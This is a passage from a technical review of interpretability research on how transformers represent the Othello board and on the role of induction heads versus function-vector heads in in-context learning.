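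In networks trained on two games, the researchers also took a direction from one game's probe and added it to the network's activations while it was following the other game. This changed the encoded board almost as effectively as the direction from the other game's own probe did, even for normal Othello and the variant with disappearing discs, whose probe directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67 (1 means identical directions). The networks had therefore learned largely shared board representations.

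For the scrambled game, the two sets of directions had a similarity of only 0.03, but the best possible rotation of one set raised it to 0.98. A single rotation of the whole residual stream, applied at any layer except the last, also let the network continue a normal game as if it were a scrambled one, with almost perfect predictions. As a baseline, random directions reached 0.68 after the same kind of alignment. Yuan and Søgaard aligned different quantities, so this figure does not apply directly to their study, but it shows how hard their similarities are to judge without a baseline.

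MetaOthello also qualifies this finding. Some move sequences are legal under two sets of rules but lead to different boards. When the network had to handle both normal Othello and the variant that flips only the outermost discs, it represented the board in mostly the same way for both games and formed a separate signal for which rules applied. Chawla and colleagues traced this signal mainly to the MLP in layer 4 and one attention head in layer 5. They could make the network favour either game's moves by changing the signal.

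The result was different for the variant with disappearing discs, whose random games almost never produce long lists of moves that are also legal in normal Othello. On such lists, probes at layer 5 were about 99 percent accurate for the normal board but only about 67 percent accurate for the variant's board. The network represented the board that was likely given its training and largely dropped the other. These results extend the linear account to new rules, but Chawla and colleagues trained each network once and used a single architecture.

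Research on chess provides some support for the Othello-GPT finding. Earlier researchers had shown that a language model trained on lists of chess moves learned to predict legal ones, but they had not examined how it represented the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found board representations in such models comparable to Othello-GPT's. This makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to Othello, though it cannot confirm the details of the Othello network.

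### Structure among the directions

A linear probe for the whole board uses 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. This description does not relate the direction for "mine on C4" to the one for "mine on C5" or "yours on C4". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) investigated whether the directions share a structure.

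Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. It also learns a linear map that turns the residual stream into a matrix B, which records how squares and states go together. The score for a given square and state is

rᵀBf

The probe uses one vector for each square and one for each state, so the vector for "mine" is the same on all 64 squares and the vector for C4 is the same for all three states. With 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, it matched the 99 percent accuracy of ordinary linear probes with 57.5 percent as many parameters. Compressing the linear probes to the same size with a standard method that ignores squares and states lowered their accuracy to 85 percent, so the probe's efficiency comes from the way it separates squares from states.

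One dimension of the learned state vectors separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated the current player's discs from the opponent's. About 60 percent of the nearest neighbours among the square vectors were also neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54 percent of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24 percent when Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards. The board positions and the design of the probe therefore account for some of the pattern, but not all of it.

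Edits based on the new probe brought the errors close to zero, even when the researchers changed several squares at once. Edits with ordinary linear probes did equally well, so their success does not show that the network itself stores squares and states separately. Lee and colleagues explicitly avoid that claim. They confirm the linear result, though not independently, since Lee and Wattenberg also worked on the 2023 paper. They also refine the earlier picture of 192 unrelated directions by showing that the directions share a structure that follows the board's layout.

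## How Othello-GPT computes its board and what the board is used for

A linear probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, and editing the encoded board changes the moves the network predicts. These results suggest, but do not establish, that the network reconstructs the board by one general procedure, as a person does by playing through a list of moves, and then derives the legal moves from that board. The network could instead reach the right board through thousands of separate shortcuts, and it could find some legal moves without the full board.

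### Legal moves before the full board

Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer identify the occupied squares by collecting the earlier moves, which is part of the first step in computing the board. A probe that distinguishes empty from occupied squares was 76.8 percent accurate before those heads and 98.9 percent just after them.

Working out who owns each disc is harder. Some heads attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's. The network also has a linear direction for each square that indicates whether the latest move flipped the disc there. Subtracting this direction for a flipped disc made the predicted moves better match a board where that disc had not flipped, reducing the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486. The network therefore uses information about flips as well as about the resulting board.

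Othello-GPT cannot play through the game as a person would, updating the board after each move, because a game can have up to 60 moves and the model has only eight layers.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network completes the board before it finds the legal moves. At every layer, they tried to read the board with their probes and the legal moves by applying the network's final output table to the residual stream. From about move 30, the legal moves were often all correct at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. It still happened when they required only 90 percent of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that made each move legal.

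They suggested that simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when few empty squares are left and most of them are legal moves. But the network still uses the board at that stage. Edits made after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112, almost as low as for games in general. This refines the claim that the network gets its moves from the board. The board influences the moves throughout the game, but the network probably also finds them in other ways.

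### A neuron that guesses who owns three discs

In 2024 four researchers examined both steps in more detail, working under Nanda in the mentoring programme that had earlier produced the glitch-token post. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT had learned to compute the board with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules that each cover a small area. They could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues also used the phrase "bag of heuristics" to describe how language models do arithmetic.

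Their main example was L1N421, which is neuron 421 in the MLP of layer 1 (the layers are numbered 0 to 7). It follows a rule about A4, a square on the edge of the board, and the three squares that lead inwards from it:

*If the opponent has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".*

"Theirs" is another name for the label "yours". The rule needs no check for whether D4 is occupied, because D4 is one of the four central squares, which have discs from the start.

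The case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traced how the neuron takes account of B4:

1. When a player moves on A4, a neuron in layer 0 detects the move and pushes L1N421 to fire.
2. If B4 is empty, another neuron in layer 0 pushes harder in the opposite direction and stops L1N421 from firing.
3. If B4 is occupied, three attention heads in layer 0 bring that information forward from the earlier move and turn off the blocking neuron. L1N421 can then fire.

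The case study did not trace the corresponding check for C4.

This rule can fail because it checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not who owns them. A move on A4 might flip discs along the edge or a diagonal and leave those on B4 and C4 unchanged. L1N421 fired in 44 of the 50 games examined and stayed off in the other six, where B4 or C4 was empty. In seven of the 44, at least one of the two discs belonged to the player about to move, so the neuron shifted the encoded board in the wrong direction.

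Later layers corrected the error in all seven games. In one of them, a probe read C4 as "theirs" after layer 1, was ambiguous after layer 2, and correctly read it as "mine" after layer 3. We would expect this if the network combined many imperfect rules, but this evidence covers a very small part of the whole computation. The rule accounted for 20 to 25 percent of a single change in the encoding of C4, in one game, and the case study left the broader claim about the board to future work.

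### Neurons for legal moves

The team had wider evidence about the second step, in which the model computes the legal moves from the board. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, with 15 to 18 for each square where a player can move. The team looked for neurons that fire when any pattern in a group makes a particular move legal.

They found 610 neurons that did this with an F1 score above 0.99 on 60,000 boards. An F1 score combines how often a neuron is right when it fires with the share of relevant cases in which it fires, and a perfect score is 1. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 alone covered 75.2 percent of the patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and placing fewer restrictions on which neurons counted raised the coverage to 90.6 percent.

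Ablating these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 percent on average and changed the probabilities of other squares by 0.03 percent. The effect is specific, but its small size suggests that other components support the same moves.

Ablating the pattern neurons in the last layer instead raised the move's probability by an average of 15 percent. The team suggested that these neurons keep any one legal move from getting too much probability. Because the training games consisted of random legal moves, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

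Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played so far. That number is a useful cue because, for example, nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves.

### Whether a neater method would fit

One commenter on the team's report doubted that a transformer of this depth has a better solution available than a "bag of heuristics". The discs a move flips depend on all the earlier flips, but a transformer processes all the moves in parallel, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed.

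Suppose Othello-GPT finishes computing the board after move 29 at layer 5. Layer 5 cannot use that board to compute the board after move 30, because both are outputs of the same layer. It has to use the unfinished boards from earlier layers, which are estimates that later layers may correct. A network that computes its board this way would contain many rules that are usually right but sometimes wrong, even if it had learned one of the best methods available to it.

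Another commenter pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks. If we saw only those checks, we might not realise that a few lines of code had generated them. The same could be true of Othello-GPT if its rules for different parts of the board follow a common template. L1N421's rule does not carry over to other squares, but other neurons could still apply similar rules there. "One algorithm" and "many heuristics" could therefore describe the same computation at different levels of detail.

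### How much of the network the rules explain

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for such rules. Two of its authors had also worked on the 2024 report, so this check was not entirely independent. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. For example, the first question might be whether C4 is "mine" and the next whether D4 is empty.

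In layer 5, the trees had an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing the rule-like neurons' activations with their trees' predictions kept the network's legal-move accuracy high, but removing these neurons or replacing their activations with averages reduced it sharply. The trees therefore capture much of what these neurons contribute.

The researchers also tested more precisely whether each rule matters for the pattern it describes. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that would make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They then ablated the neurons whose trees matched one pattern. The move's probability fell by 0.057 on average in positions that contained only that pattern, and by 0.031 in positions that contained only the other.

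The difference was larger for severe drops. The move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 5.8 percent of the targeted positions and 1.5 percent of the controls. Without the 12 playable squares next to the centre, the figures were 7.7 and 0.76 percent, about a tenfold difference. Even in the targeted positions, the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues concluded that they had missed other mechanisms.

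The claim that many neurons detect specific patterns that make moves legal has held. The evidence that similar rules build the board is weaker. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025), a forum post based on a bachelor's thesis, proposed a more general mechanism for part of the board computation. Attention heads copy each disc's ownership from the boards encoded at earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. The result is roughly the disc's owner after its last flip. Because the heads combine information from about ten moves, they can also correct mistakes in the board encoded at the previous move.

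Maar tested the proposed mechanism by keeping only the information it uses and checking whether the attention layers still assigned each disc to the same player. The assignments matched 81.8 percent of the time, and up to 97 percent for some combinations of layer, square and move number. Maar called the mechanism a rough approximation of what these layers do.

The copied board still needs updating for the latest move, and Maar expected individual neurons to do this by following rules about which discs to flip. Some neurons seemed to follow such rules. Maar then ablated every neuron except those whose rules applied to the current move. In most layers, this reproduced the network's flips no better than ablating all the neurons. Maar considered this mild evidence against the heuristics account, but had tested only one set of rules and warned that the code might contain a bug.

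Singh and colleagues describe the post as identifying global "flip" circuits that are explicitly not rule-based. This goes further than the post does. Its positive result was about copying, and its account of flipping was rule-based and failed. Researchers disagree about whether local rules are enough to explain how the network computes the board.

### Testing for a world model from the outside

Many papers call the encoded board a world model, meaning an internal representation of the situation that produced the data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested for one using only a network's outputs. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same Othello board, where the same continuations are legal, so a network that tracks the board should accept the same continuations after each sequence. The paper's compression test checks whether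 it does. The network trained on random games did well, while the one trained on championship games did badly.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder test. It examines a network's inductive bias, its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others from few examples. They argued that if a network has learned the board, it should rely on the board when it learns a new task.

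They first trained a 12-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games, after which its top prediction was legal 99.9 percent of the time. They then gave it artificial tasks:

1. Assign each board a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Train a copy of the network on 100 move sequences, each labelled according to the board it leads to.
3. Record the labels this copy predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of examples, starting each time from the original network.

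One metric, "respecting state", measures how consistently the copies give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board. The other, "distinguishing state", measures how often they give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. On both metrics, a perfect score is 1 and an uninformative model scores 0. A network needs to do well on both, because one that always predicted the same label would get a perfect score on respecting state.

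| Transformer | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|
| Without Othello pretraining | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| With Othello pretraining | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Pretraining on Othello made no real difference to the first score but lowered the second considerably. The pretrained transformer was more likely to treat different boards as the same.

Vafa and colleagues suggested that the network groups boards by their legal next moves, since its original training only required it to predict the next move. That training did not require it to distinguish, for example, two boards that differ only in the owner of a disc that no legal move depends on. Consistent with this, the transformer's second score was 0.458 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. Four other kinds of network showed the same pattern.

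They found further support when they trained Mamba models, which have a different architecture, to predict the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often had the same legal moves as the true one.

But this grouping cannot explain most of the drop from 0.843 to 0.624. The overall score of 0.624 is almost identical to the score for boards with different legal moves, so boards with the same legal moves must have been very rare in the sample. The comparison also lacks a baseline from an untrained network. Boards with the same legal moves may share more discs than other boards do, which might make them harder to tell apart in any network.

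### Learning new tasks and storing the board

A more basic objection is that the test measures how a network learns new tasks, not what it stores. Vafa and colleagues say this themselves and consider it an advantage, since a probe cannot determine what the network will rely on in a new task. A low score therefore does not show that the board is missing from the network.

The random labels may also be a poor match for how the network encodes the board. The network has separate directions for individual squares, so boards that differ in only a few discs should have similar encodings. After training on a few labels, such a network might well give similar boards the same label, which would lower its score for distinguishing state even if it had encoded every square correctly. The test also covered only the first ten moves, when boards have few discs that could differ.

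On more natural tasks, pretraining clearly helped. Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer to answer three questions about the board, with these accuracies:

| Question | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more black discs or white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

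They argued that networks with better scores on their two metrics also did better on these questions, but they reported the correlations without their signs. The correlations with accuracy, calculated from the paper's tables, are negative for all three questions. For example, pretraining lowered the transformer's combined score but raised its accuracy on every question. The metrics therefore don't reliably indicate whether a network can reuse what it has learned about the board.

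Singh and colleagues trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" at layer 5 of Othello-GPT, where they were 99.4 percent accurate. After the researchers removed the directions those probes used, newly trained probes were 33 percent accurate, no better than guessing among three options. The network therefore has no second linear copy of the board at that layer. This makes it less likely that the encoding is just one of many equally good ways to read the board from the same activations, but it does not show that the network will use the board for a new task.

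### Squares that do not affect the next move

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offered a way to reconcile the two sets of results. They called a disc useful if changing its owner would change the legal next moves, and useless otherwise, though a useless disc can still matter later in the game. They could decode the owners of both kinds with probes, but less well for useless discs, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

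Their explanation concerns the gradient, the signal that tells a network how to change its weights during training. They divided the gradient for a given layer and position into three parts:

- The **direct** part comes from errors in predicting the next move, and acts through the encoding at that layer and position.
- The **pre-cached** part comes from errors in predicting later moves. It reaches the current encoding because attention heads at later positions read from it.
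- The **shared** part does not pass through the current encoding at all. It still affects that encoding because the network uses the same weights at every position.

To measure each part's influence, Rofin and colleagues trained a network, found the directions that encoded its board, and then repeated the training from the same starting weights with the games in the same order. At each step of the repeat, they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved the encoding towards its final form. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the totals. A positive total means that the part helped to form the encoding.

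| Part of the gradient | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part helps the network encode useful discs but has no clear effect on useless ones. Useless discs get their signal from the other two parts, mostly the shared one. A disc that doesn't affect the next move in one position will affect it in another, and the weights that learn to track it in the second position also operate in the first. This explains why the network encodes the whole board even though each prediction requires only some of it.

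The researchers also trained a network without the pre-cached part, by stopping errors on later moves from affecting earlier positions. Training was much less stable, the network never predicted moves as well as a normal one, and probes recovered the board much less accurately. This supports the claim that later moves help to form the board, though the network's poorer grasp of the game could also account for some of the drop in probe accuracy.

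These experiments used a single random seed and a six-layer network, smaller than Othello-GPT, and measured the gradient's influence for only 16 central squares. The influence also varied considerably between squares and stages of the game. Rofin and colleagues say their results explain why networks favour distinctions that change the legal moves, but they did not repeat the random-label tasks. Their account does not explain why pretraining also made the transformer worse at separating boards with different legal moves.

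The claim that Othello-GPT has a world model has held up, if "world model" means an encoding of the board that affects its moves. Researchers dispute whether such a network will use the board to learn new tasks, because pretraining lowers its scores on random labels but improves its answers to ordinary questions about the board.

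## Induction heads and in-context learning

A language model can pick up a task from its prompt alone, with no change to its weights. This ability is called in-context learning, and induction heads are the best-known proposed mechanism for it. Researchers largely agree on what these heads do but disagree about how much in-context learning they account for. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring in-context learning in two different ways.

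### How two heads continue a pattern

Take the text "blick dorn sefa tum blick", and suppose that each made-up word is a single token. Training data cannot tell a model what follows "blick", but "dorn" followed it earlier in this text, so "dorn" is a sensible guess. Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers make this guess with a pair of heads:

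1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies the identity of each token to the position after it. The position of "dorn" now carries a mark for "blick".
2. In the second layer, an induction head working at the final "blick" looks for an earlier position marked "blick", and finds the position of "dorn".
3. The induction head copies "dorn" from that position and raises its logit.

| Position | Token | Mark from the first layer | Does the mark match the current "blick"? |
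|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blick | none | No |
| 2 | dorn | blick | Yes |
| 3 | sefa | dorn | No |
| 4 | tum | sefa | No |
| 5 | blick | tum | No |

The head computes a vector called a query at the position where it is working, i, and a vector called a key at each position it could copy from, j. If x(i) stands for the token at position i, an idealised induction head computes

- query: q(i) = Q x(i)
- key: k(j) = K x(j − 1)
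- score: s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j)

The network learns the matrices Q and K, which make the score high when x(i) and x(j − 1) are the same token and low otherwise. A standard formula turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, so at the final "blick" almost all the weight falls on position 2. Separate matrices act on x(j), the token at the chosen position, to determine what the head copies. The head therefore finds "dorn" by the token before it and copies "dorn" itself.

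A one-layer transformer cannot do this. A head's score depends only on the vectors at the two positions, and without an earlier head, the vector for "dorn" contains no information about "blick".

Different circuits can produce the same induction behaviour. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second method, in which an earlier head finds previous occurrences of the current token and passes on their positions. The induction head then attends one position further on and copies the token there.

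The wiring is also hard to read in models with MLP layers, so Olsson's team defined induction heads by what they do on repeated sequences of random tokens. Random tokens rule out heads that merely know which words tend to go together. The team gave each head two scores:

- The **prefix-matching score** is the average share of attention that a token gives to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. The test sequence is 25 random tokens, repeated four times.
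- The **copying score** measures how far the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, compared with the other tokens in the sequence. It runs from −1 to 1.

### Early and sudden formation

Olsson and colleagues claimed that induction heads form abruptly in all transformers with more than one layer, and that these heads account for most in-context learning. Later work has treated the two claims very differently.

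"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters, to study when induction heads form. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. For the large models, this was 1 to 2 percent of the way through. The loss curve also had a bump in this window. One-layer models had neither the heads nor the bump.

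The paper included comments from two outside researchers who had looked for the same heads. Adam Scherlis reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had reliably found them in two-layer models. His group replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much this reduced the loss increase caused by ablating the head. For the previous-token head, the replacement avoided 99 percent of the increase. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and the first token avoided about 65 percent, and including matches on two consecutive tokens avoided another 10 percent. The simple rule therefore explains most, but not all, of what an induction head contributes. Tom Lieberum, later a co-author of the modular addition work, found heads that met the behavioural definition in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

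In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) saw the same sharp rise in seven Pythia models at around step 1,000 of 143,000. That is roughly 2 billion tokens into a training run of about 300 billion, close to the 2022 window. Trott found previous-token heads forming at about the same point in the same family of models, as we would expect from the two-head mechanism.

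It was less clear why induction heads emerge suddenly. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024) treated this as an open question, along with why models have several such heads. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) gave a partial answer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, using a minimal task and a modified transformer. They proved that training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions, and found in experiments that three of these account for the induction head. For long inputs, the time until the head emerges grows roughly with the square of the input length.

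The claim that induction heads exist and form early and abruptly in training has held up. The two-head mechanism has too, at least in small models, where researchers can check it against the weights. Makou and colleagues also found a shared core in the copying circuits of most of their Pythia models, which suggests that the mechanism is stable.

### Two measures of in-context learning

One way to measure in-context learning is to see how much easier prediction becomes later in a text. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, averaged over many texts. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference:

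token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

A value of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at the later position.

The other measure is few-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly when its prompt includes a few worked examples. For example, if a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", and then gives "early", the right answer is "late".

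Literal copying helps much more with the first measure than with the antonym prompt. Long texts repeat names and phrases, and a head that finds the earlier occurrence can lower the loss on the later one. But "late" doesn't appear in the antonym prompt, so a head that only copies tokens has nothing useful to copy.

The 2022 paper had already reported a result suggesting that the token-loss difference would not closely track few-shot ability. Once the heads had formed, the difference was about 0.4 in every model, whether it had two layers or 13 billion parameters, while few-shot ability grows with model size. Large models still predicted better throughout the text, but they gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, before the measurement began.

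### The 2022 case that induction heads do most of the work

Olsson and colleagues used the loss measure because it does not depend on a choice of tasks. They hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning, offered "preliminary and indirect evidence" for this, and graded the evidence by type of model. The small models had one to six layers.

| Claim | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
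|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads supply some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They supply most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Some of the evidence was about timing. The token-loss difference rose from below 0.15 before the heads formed to about 0.4 afterwards, with more than three quarters of the final amount appearing while they formed. Individual predictions also changed as the mechanism would suggest. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had occurred, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

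"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" acknowledges that timing alone could mislead. Induction heads form around the time in-context learning improves, but this might also be when heads in different layers first learn to work together, which would allow other mechanisms to form too. For the large models, the paper had only about 15 snapshots across all of training, so the coincidence in timing is weaker evidence.

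They therefore changed the architecture so that induction would need only one layer. In the altered models, each head could mix the key at a position with the key from the position before:

new k(j) = m k(j) + (1 − m) k(j − 1)

Each head learned its own m, a number between 0 and 1. With m near 0, the key for "dorn" encodes "blick", so no previous-token head is needed. If induction heads drive the improvement, one-layer models should now show it too. They did, and two-layer models improved earlier than before. These results are good evidence that the ability to match on the previous token triggers the improvement, although they don't show what larger models add later.

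The strongest evidence came from ablating heads one at a time. In small models without MLP layers, almost all the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Ablations are easy to interpret in these models because the logits are close to a sum of the heads' contributions. They are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, since removing a head can disrupt neurons that rely on its output, and another head may compensate for its loss. The large models were not ablated because doing so would have taken too much compute.

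For large models, the paper instead offered examples from its 13-billion-parameter model. One head that met the definition on random tokens also attended to the right words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another handled a made-up classification task that labelled month-animal pairs 0, month-fruit pairs 1, colour-animal pairs 2 and colour-fruit pairs 3. That head gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier examples of the correct class. A literal induction head predicts B after A because B followed A earlier. Olsson's team suggested that these heads follow a looser rule, in which they find something similar to A and predict something similar to what followed it.

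"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" included a warning that later proved important: its case was stronger for the moment when induction heads form than for the end of training, since other mechanisms could develop later without changing the in-context learning score.

### Ablating induction heads in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the kind of ablation that the 2022 paper lacked and measured few-shot accuracy. They ranked the heads of two public models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, by prefix-matching score. In the Llama model, about 3 percent of the heads scored at least 0.3, and some scored as high as 0.98. They then replaced the outputs of the top 1 percent (about ten heads in Llama) or 3 percent with averages. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in the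 same layers.

Their pattern tasks used arbitrary labels, so that the models had to learn from the examples. In the repetition task, sequences such as "X H X H" had the label "Foo" and random letters had the label "Bar". In the recursion task, "Foo" marked sequences such as "V D D D". In a word task, one label went with a fruit followed by an animal and the other with a piece of furniture followed by a profession. With ten examples in the prompt, the models had these accuracies, where guessing would give about 50 percent:

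| Model and task | No ablation | 1% induction heads | 1% random heads | 3% induction heads | 3% random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama, recursion | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

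Ablating about 30 of Llama's 1,024 heads left it barely better than guessing on the letter tasks. InternLM2 was more robust but still lost far more accuracy than it did from random ablations.

They also tested ordinary language tasks and calculated how much the examples improved each model's accuracy. On a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, ablating 1 percent of Llama's heads, chosen from its induction heads, cut this benefit by 63.8 percent, while ablating random heads cut it by 11.8 percent. On sentiment classification, the ablated model did slightly worse with ten examples than with none. On hate speech detection, however, ablating induction heads had no more effect than ablating random ones.

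In a finer test, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction would require. On the pattern tasks, a head could no longer attend to anything that followed an earlier item of the same kind as the current one. Blocking this attention in 1 percent of Llama's heads cut accuracy on the repetition task to 65.3 percent, nearly as far as ablating those heads did. In InternLM2, blocking usually did more harm than ablation. They concluded that the heads contribute through this pattern of attention.

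These large effects in working language models make it hard to argue that heads with high prefix-matching scores are irrelevant to few-shot learning. They do not establish that induction makes those heads useful, because a head that scores highly on repeated random tokens can also do something else. The paper also notes that ablating one part of a model cannot show that no other part plays a similar role.

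### Function vectors

A candidate for that something else already existed. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that tell a model which task its examples demonstrate. For antonyms, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on many prompts that contain antonym pairs, and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the pairs no longer demonstrate anything.
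3. Put one head's average output back into a run with shuffled answers, and measure how much the probability of the right antonym rises.
4. Repeat for every head and every task, and select the heads with the largest average effect.
5. Add up the selected heads' average outputs for antonyms. The sum is the function vector for that task.

Todd and colleagues built a function vector from ten of GPT-J's 448 heads. They gave the model a single word with no examples and added the vector to its residual stream about a third of the way through its layers. Across six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and translation into French, accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, it rose from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. These figures cover only questions each model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector brings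 out.

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given "The word 'x' means", with a real word in place of x, GPT-J almost never continued with that word's antonym. Adding the antonym vector made it do so 55.2 percent of the time.

This is difficult to explain as copying. The prompt contains no earlier example to copy from, and the vector is an average over prompts about many different words, so it cannot contain the antonym of a new one. It must specify the operation that later layers apply to the word to produce the answer. The vector also does more than promote a list of likely answers. A vector built to promote the same top 100 words as the antonym vector reached 4.8 percent accuracy, compared with 48.2 percent for the original.

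Function-vector heads can be mistaken for induction heads because they attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head would if it matched each question to the current one. But some function-vector heads do not attend this way on other texts with repeated tokens.

The resemblance also weakens Crosbie and Shutova's blocking test. Their prompts ended with a colon, and every earlier colon had a label after it, so the test stopped heads at the last position from attending to the labels. This would have blocked a function-vector head too. The test shows that looking back at the examples matters, but it does not distinguish between heads that copied an answer and heads that extracted the task.

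### Controlling for heads that are both kinds

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score, and took the top 2 percent on each. In seven of the models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. The scores were still related, because in most models a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

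Ablating induction heads may therefore also remove some of the function-vector mechanism. When the researchers didn't control for this, ablating either kind of head reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads, and function-vector heads had the larger effect. They then repeated the test but spared any head in the top 2 percent on the score for the other kind.

Ablating function-vector heads still did serious damage, but in models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads now did about as little as ablating random heads. In the smallest model, ablating either kind did about equal damage, and the gap widened as the models got larger. This suggests that the damage in earlier ablations, including Crosbie and Shutova's, came largely from heads that performed both functions.

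The comparison favors function-vector heads in one respect. The researchers identified induction heads by their attention on random tokens, but chose function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers, so one would expect the latter to matter more for few-shot accuracy. They reduced this bias by choosing the function-vector heads on one set of tasks and testing them on another, although the prompt formats were similar. The bias also doesn't explain why induction heads did no better than random ones.

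The result may not cover the tasks on which induction heads had looked most important. Yin and Steinhardt tested 19 natural-language tasks, but they did not repeat the letter patterns or test Llama-3-8B or InternLM2. Copying a label such as "Foo" from a matching example might rely on induction more than producing an antonym does.

On the token-loss difference, the ranking was reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads had a larger effect than ablating function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. This supports the 2022 claim that induction heads contribute to the fall in loss, but it doesn't show that they supply most of it, since neither study measured their total share in a large model. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, ablating either kind had no more effect than ablating random heads. This appears to conflict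 with the 2022 result in small models with MLP layers, but the ablations differed, because Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time and kept the attention patterns of later heads fixed.

### Heads that change their job during training

Saved checkpoints of seven Pythia models helped explain why the two scores are related. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000, and few-shot accuracy started to improve at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and grew stronger until the end of training, while few-shot accuracy kept rising. The 2022 paper had warned that its score might miss this kind of later development.

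Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that declined during training. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. They favour the explanation that induction is a stepping stone, a simple method that some heads use until they learn a better one. This does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

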